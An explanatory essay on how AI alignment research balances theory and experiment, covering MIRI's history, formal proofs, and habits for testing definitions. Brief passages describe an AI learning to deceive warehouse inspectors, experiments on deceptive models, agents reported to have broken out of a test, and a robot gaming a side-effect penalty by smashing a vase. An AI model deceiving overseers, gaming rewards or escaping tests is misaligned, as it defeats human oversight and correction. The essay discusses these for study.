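MIRI's early plan was to turn philosophical questions into mathematics and the mathematics into software. *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering*, which MIRI published in 2013, used the study of causation as its precedent. Philosophers had argued for centuries about how anyone can learn what causes what. In the 1990s, Judea Pearl and others showed that people can sometimes infer causes from data without an experiment, and engineers then wrote programs that do this in seconds.

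MIRI warned that people are much better at turning mathematics into engineering than at turning philosophy into mathematics without leaving anything out. Its example was Solomonoff induction, AIXI's prediction method, which gives shorter programs more weight. MIRI thought some sophisticated thinkers were wrong to call it a complete solution to the problem of learning from experience. Among other things, it leaves out the fact that a real predictor is part of the world it predicts.

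Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, defended its choice of problems in the same year. He began with the joke about a drunk man who probably dropped his wallet across the street but looks for it under a streetlight because the light is better there. In a medical example from the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack patients drugs that steadied the heartbeat, because patients with steady heartbeats were more likely to survive. By the early 1990s, cardiologists had realised that patients on the drugs were only a third as likely to survive. By one account, the drugs were killing about 56,000 people a year.

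Muehlhauser still recommended starting with the easier problem, because solving it often teaches a researcher something about the hard one. He borrowed a method from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who advises replacing an unanswerable question Q with an answerable question Q′ that captures part of it. For MIRI, Q was how to ensure that an AI still serves its purpose after rewriting itself many times, and Q′ was how an agent can approve its successors despite Löb's theorem. This gave MIRI several precise problems and a way to recognise progress. Muehlhauser added that anyone who solves Q′ has to go back and check which parts of Q remain unsolved.

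One researcher replied that people may never go back. Philosophers had written dozens of papers on the Sleeping Beauty problem, which asks what probability a woman should assign to the result of a coin toss when she may have been woken before and forgotten it. The researcher thought only the first few papers had helped, and that it had worked better to collect many vague questions and look for one idea that answered them all. That approach had led to updateless decision theory. Someone else pointed out that the precise puzzles had supplied the questions the new theory needed to answer, and the two largely agreed in the end.

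MIRI chose to work on formal problems without predicting that developers would build AI from theorems. In Open Philanthropy's *10-27-2013 conversation about MIRI strategy*, a participant explaining MIRI's plans said that the fastest route to general AI was probably "some massive kluge" of machine learning and narrow algorithms. Rob Bensinger of MIRI later recalled that when its researchers tried to sketch how to align an AI, they immediately ran into problems with self-reference and counterfactuals. He said they worked on these problems to get them out of the way quickly. Bensinger wrote this in 2021 in reply to a critic, and in hindsight he may have remembered the work as more orderly than it was.

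### Deconfusion and a failed bet

MIRI's *2018 Update* described the aim of its research as deconfusion. Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, explained this as becoming able to think about a topic without "continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example was infinity. If 8 + ∞ = ∞, subtracting ∞ from both sides seems to show that 8 = 0. Even the best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about this, but a student today can learn to avoid the mistake because later mathematicians worked out coherent concepts. Soares hoped that work such as logical induction would similarly help future developers understand the alignment problem, though he didn't expect it to tell them directly how to build a safe system.

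This makes people less likely to treat an easy model as a blueprint, but it also makes progress harder to judge. Soares acknowledged that people would have to judge the deconfusion mostly by abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations. MIRI had also decided not to publish its research by default, so outsiders often couldn't examine even the arguments.

The same update explained a turn towards engineering that had begun in 2017. MIRI was recruiting programmers to build software for testing its intuitions. It also wanted a method that people could understand from the start, as an alternative to gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that developers use to train neural networks. Soares wrote that nobody involved expected the research "to die soon". Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), he reported that the project had "largely failed". He didn't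 know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory.

The failed project was the one that relied most on software, though many people took its failure as evidence against mathematical theory. MIRI continued its work on embedded agents. The public work from 2020 that it found most interesting was theoretical, including infra-Bayesianism and a new way of describing the boundary between an agent and its environment.

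The failure isn't good evidence against engineering either, because MIRI's programmers weren't studying the kind of AI that other developers were building. Bensinger suggested placing research on two scales, one running from whiteboards to code and the other from current AI to new kinds of AI. The 2017 project used code to study new kinds of AI. Experiments on chatbots also use code, but they study current AI, so they may succeed or fail for quite different reasons.

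In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, an employee responded to a question about why anyone should fund MIRI with a personal view of its record. The employee thought that a research push in 2020 and 2021 had been absolutely the right bet, although essentially nothing came of it. That may be true, but outsiders who can't see the work can't tell a good bet that lost from a bad one. The employee also considered MIRI's earlier theoretical research a clear success because many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agents. Outsiders can check that claim, but ideas can influence discussions without making a system safer.

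MIRI later made policy and communications its main focus, and a former employee said in 2026 that technical research continued on a much smaller scale. Lack of time was an important reason for these changes. Bensinger said MIRI had diversified mainly because it thought advanced AI might arrive before the theory was finished. Soares cited slow progress as one reason for losing hope in the 2017 project. So a researcher who expects more time could accept MIRI's account and still choose theory.

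### Whether intelligence has a simple theory

In 2018, the AI researcher Richard Ngo used the term "realism about rationality" for, roughly, the view that there is a simple and powerful theory of rational thought. Disagreement about this view underlies many of these choices. Realists expect intelligence to resemble momentum in physics, which at ordinary speeds is mass times velocity for both a tennis ball and a planet. Sceptics expect it to be more like fitness in biology, which is also a useful concept, although what makes an animal fit depends on where it lives and what else lives there.

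If intelligence resembles momentum, a theorem about an ideal agent should apply approximately to real ones, as the law of falling bodies does when air resistance is small. If it resembles fitness, developers may learn very little about their own systems from the ideal agent. Ngo leaned towards the second view. Bensinger's case for theory doesn't require intelligence to resemble momentum, however. Like Yudkowsky in his comparison with perfect chess, he saw confusion about something as basic as decision theory as a warning sign, even if developers never use the theory directly.

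Other researchers have used theory without putting formal models first. Leike and colleagues, who proposed reward modelling in 2018, treated formal results as aids to intuition. In 2021, Paul Christiano described a method that looks for worst cases and doesn't require a formal model first. He proposes a way to train an AI, then tries to think of a plausible story in which the training produces a system that deliberately deceives people. If he finds one, he changes the proposal and tries again.

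Suppose a company trains an AI to report what is in a warehouse and rewards it when inspectors accept its reports. The AI might learn to report what an inspector would believe after watching the cameras. It would do well in training, but if a thief put a photograph of full shelves in front of a camera, it would report that the shelves were full. A researcher can see that the reward allows this without defining deception or training the system. The drawback of testing proposals with stories like this is that a flawed proposal can survive because nobody has thought of the story that exposes the flaw.

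Jacob Steinhardt, who had criticised the work on tiling agents, argued in 2022 that machine-learning researchers undervalue thought experiments. Engineers tend to extrapolate from problems in existing systems, but a larger amount of something can behave in a new way. For example, enough uranium packed together starts a chain reaction that a small piece cannot sustain. If each atom that splits makes 0.9 others split on average, one split leads to about 10 in total, but if each makes 1.1 others split, the hundredth round alone contains almost 14,000. Steinhardt also thought that experimental findings often carry over further than people with a philosophical approach expect, so he wanted researchers to use both thought experiments and empirical work.

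### The case for theorems

Advocates of theorems start from the same worry about larger systems. A proof can cover systems and situations that nobody has tested. For example, a proof that a sorting algorithm works applies to lists far longer than any tester has used. If the proxy an AI optimizes matches what people want only while the system is too weak to exploit the differences, tests on weak systems will give misleadingly good results.

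In one online discussion, a researcher who favoured experiments expected less harmful failures to appear before more harmful ones with the same causes, giving people a chance to understand and fix them. For example, developers have already learned something about proxies from recommendation systems that maximise clicks. A defender of theory replied that very capable systems might have some problems that never appear in a milder form. The first researcher had instead expected people to disagree about whether developers would fix the underlying cause or only apply a superficial patch.

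Theorems can also fail to carry over. One critic imagined a team with a flawless proof about training that treats it as a continuous process, although real training moves in separate steps. A small example shows why this matters. Suppose training should reduce x² by moving x towards zero. In the continuous version, x always approaches zero. In the version with steps, each new value is

$$x_{\text{new}}=x-2\eta x=(1-2\eta)x,$$

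where η is the step size. If η is 0.1, x shrinks by 20% at each step. If η is 1.1, x changes sign and grows by 20% at each step, so it never settles. The theorem about the continuous process is still true, but it doesn't apply to this computer.

The advocate of theorems accepted that assumptions need testing, and planned to prove simple results first, check them in experiments, and build on them only after they had held up. The experiments would test whether the assumptions are true of real systems. Another researcher observed that in most engineering, tests serve as a second check on principles that people already understand. Engineers also add a safety factor, for instance by making a beam twice as strong as it needs to be, but nobody knows which number to double to make an AI system safer.

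*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* raises a related objection to Yudkowsky and Soares, arguing that nobody can test their theory of how AI systems learn if it makes predictions only about future superintelligent systems. This objection doesn't apply to a theorem, which follows from its assumptions, but the claim that real systems meet those assumptions is still open to it. Such claims can be testable, as Xu and colleagues showed when they derived predictions about current language models from their theory of mistaken beliefs.

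Hatfield-Dodds, who works on software testing, considers even a small language model of a few billion parameters far too complicated for formal proof. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he regards the gaps between the specification, the program and the real world as serious difficulties. His tool, Hypothesis, doesn't require a full specification. A programmer might state only that compressing and then unpacking a file should return the original file, and the tool looks for inputs that break this rule. It tests the actual program, but gives no guarantee about inputs it didn't try.

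### When an experiment is the easy substitute

Experimenters can also replace a hard question with an easier one. Critics writing in 2026 called this the projection problem. Researchers start with a worry about superintelligent AI, such as that it might deceive people to protect its goals. Since they can't test such a system, they give a current language model a scenario with conflicting instructions. The model has to follow one or the other, and if it follows the alarming one, the researchers may report that choice as evidence of a tendency to deceive.

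In Muehlhauser's terms, Q is whether a very capable AI with goals of its own would deceive people, and Q′ is whether a particular model will write something deceptive in a particular scenario. The critics think an answer to Q′ mostly shows that the model can reason about the scenario and that its training is fragile. They compare using Q′ to answer Q to predicting that future AI will be deeply spiritual because a chatbot can write about the oneness of the universe.

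They also argue that research on existential risk can gradually turn into ordinary product safety. Testing and monitoring current models is useful, but companies already have commercial reasons to pay for it. This work may also speed up adoption, just as charitable research on self-driving car safety would probably put more of those cars on the road.

This is a good reason to ask what would count as evidence about Q, but the critics overstate their case. They assume that current models are too inconsistent for long-term deception, which becomes less convincing as models improve. The agents that METR described in August 2026 had broken out of a test, so the gap between laboratory scenarios and real behaviour may be narrower than the critics thought. Experimenters can also reduce the problem by varying the scenario. Unprompted deception across many ordinary tasks is much harder to dismiss than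 deception that appears only when the instructions practically demand it, which is weak evidence of a model's tendencies.

### Elegance traps

Dmitry Vaintrob (2025), in *Is theory good or bad for AI safety?*, describes "elegance traps", in which theorists lose touch with the problem after promising early results. They keep extending their one big programme to greater depth or generality long after it has stopped producing new ideas or uses. They may convince themselves that the extensions are useful, or attach applications that don't really depend on the theory.

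Researchers caught in such a trap have difficulty recognising it, because following a sense of elegance has also led to major discoveries. Vaintrob mentions Georg Cantor, the founder of set theory, and the physicist Paul Dirac among those whose ideas took a long time to win acceptance. He thinks their breakthroughs might have come sooner if they had done more to test and explain their ideas.

His harsher complaint is that some theoretical projects he has looked at are an excuse for scientists to continue their existing research with AI money, and others have no real content. Funders often lack the background to notice. But people who learn about this danger may start rejecting anything they don't understand, including modest ideas that would clearly improve existing methods. He says millions of dollars depend on slogans for or against theory. He gives no figures for how many projects are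 worthless, so his account is an informed impression from someone who works in the field.

### Checking a definition before relying on it

Some researchers have suggested habits that take little effort and make it easier to notice a bad formalisation early. Suppose, for example, that a researcher wants to penalise a household robot's side effects and defines them as the number of objects that end up in a different place.

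Wentworth recommends trying a concept on at least three use cases before settling on a definition. They should be as different as possible while still seeming to involve the same thing. He compares this to finding a point on a map by triangulation, which works badly if all the landmarks lie in the same direction. The researcher could consider these cases:

- **Vacuuming:** The robot pushes a lamp across the room. The definition counts this correctly.
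- **Cooking:** The robot burns a pan, which stays on the stove. The definition misses the damage, so it should cover an object's condition as well as its place.
- **Guarding the house:** A cat knocks over a plant while the robot stands still. The definition blames the robot, so the comparison should be with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing.

The improved definition counts objects whose place or condition differs from what it would have been if the robot had done nothing. Three kinds of vacuuming wouldn't have revealed either fault.

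Shimi, who described the two traps of formalisation, suggests a pre-mortem, in which the researcher assumes that the new definition has failed and tries to work out how. For example, suppose a vase is falling off a shelf. The robot earns 1 point for catching it and loses 2 points for each side effect that remains at the end of the day. If the robot had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a side effect. Catching the vase and leaving it intact scores 1 − 2 = −1. Catching it and smashing it later scores 1, because the vase ends up broken, as it would have without the robot. The highest-scoring policy is therefore to catch the vase and then smash it, which researchers call offsetting.

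Shimi checked his own definition of goal-directedness in a similar way. He looked for behaviour that, under his definition, a goal and its opposite would explain almost equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that simplicity alone can't remove this ambiguity.

His other suggestion is to refuse to write a formula for a while. He learned this from Scott Garrabrant, who keeps a problem vague until the ideas settle into a shape of their own. Meanwhile, the researcher can collect examples of what the concept should and shouldn't include:

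| Event | Is it a side effect? | First definition | Improved definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot pushes a lamp across the room | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The robot burns a pan | Yes | No | Yes |
| The cat knocks over a plant | No | Yes | No |
| The robot catches a falling vase and puts it back | No | No | Yes |
| The robot lays the table when asked | No | Yes | Yes |

The first definition correctly classifies two of the five events, and the improved one correctly classifies three. Based on the last two rows, whether something is a side effect seems to depend partly on what the owner wanted, which neither definition mentions. Someone who listed the events before choosing a definition would have had less reason to become attached to counting objects.

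No controlled evidence shows that these habits improve research, and they can catch only failures somebody thinks of. But a researcher can apply them in an afternoon, before spending years proving theorems about the definition.

### Where effort and money have gone

Shimi's *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research* (2021) divides the field into conceptual research, which clarifies the problem, and applied research, which tests ideas or adapts existing methods. He argues that both are necessary, because without applied research people would know what to do but couldn't do it in time, and without conceptual research they could build systems but wouldn't know what to watch for.

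Around 2014, MIRI was almost the whole field, and anyone who wanted to run experiments had to push against its influence. By 2021, Shimi thought applied research had far more people, publications and prestige than theory. Applied research fits the conferences that machine-learning researchers already attend, and universities teach the skills it needs. A researcher he quotes said that papers like those on logical induction and debate were very hard to publish. A field might grow in one direction for these reasons even if the problems there weren't the most important.

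Researchers still disagree about how to divide effort between theory and engineering. Wentworth dismissed almost all recent alignment research as worthless, but praised a conference on theory as an exception. One of its organisers called such blanket dismissals unfair and conceded that theory might produce useful results too late or not at all. Another researcher valued experimental work but argued that an additional theorist would now contribute more, because so few people work on foundations. This could be true even if experiments have been more useful so far.

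Some institutions now deliberately fund theory. The UK AI Security Institute does so through its Alignment Project, and ARIA funds research on formal proofs. Companies are also starting to automate alignment research. In August 2026, Anthropic presented its automated alignment researchers, which are AI systems that do this work. Such systems could reduce the effort needed to produce both theorems and experiments. But they will probably be easiest to use where a program can score the results, and no program can yet reliably judge whether a definition captures what people meant. Automation could therefore draw even more research towards problems that are easy to measure.

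In September 2026, OpenAI called for developers to make safety cases before training frontier models, the most capable AI systems. A developer can't test a system that doesn't exist yet, so it would have to base the case on tests of earlier systems, a theory of what training produces, or both. It would also have to write down why the new system should behave like those already studied.
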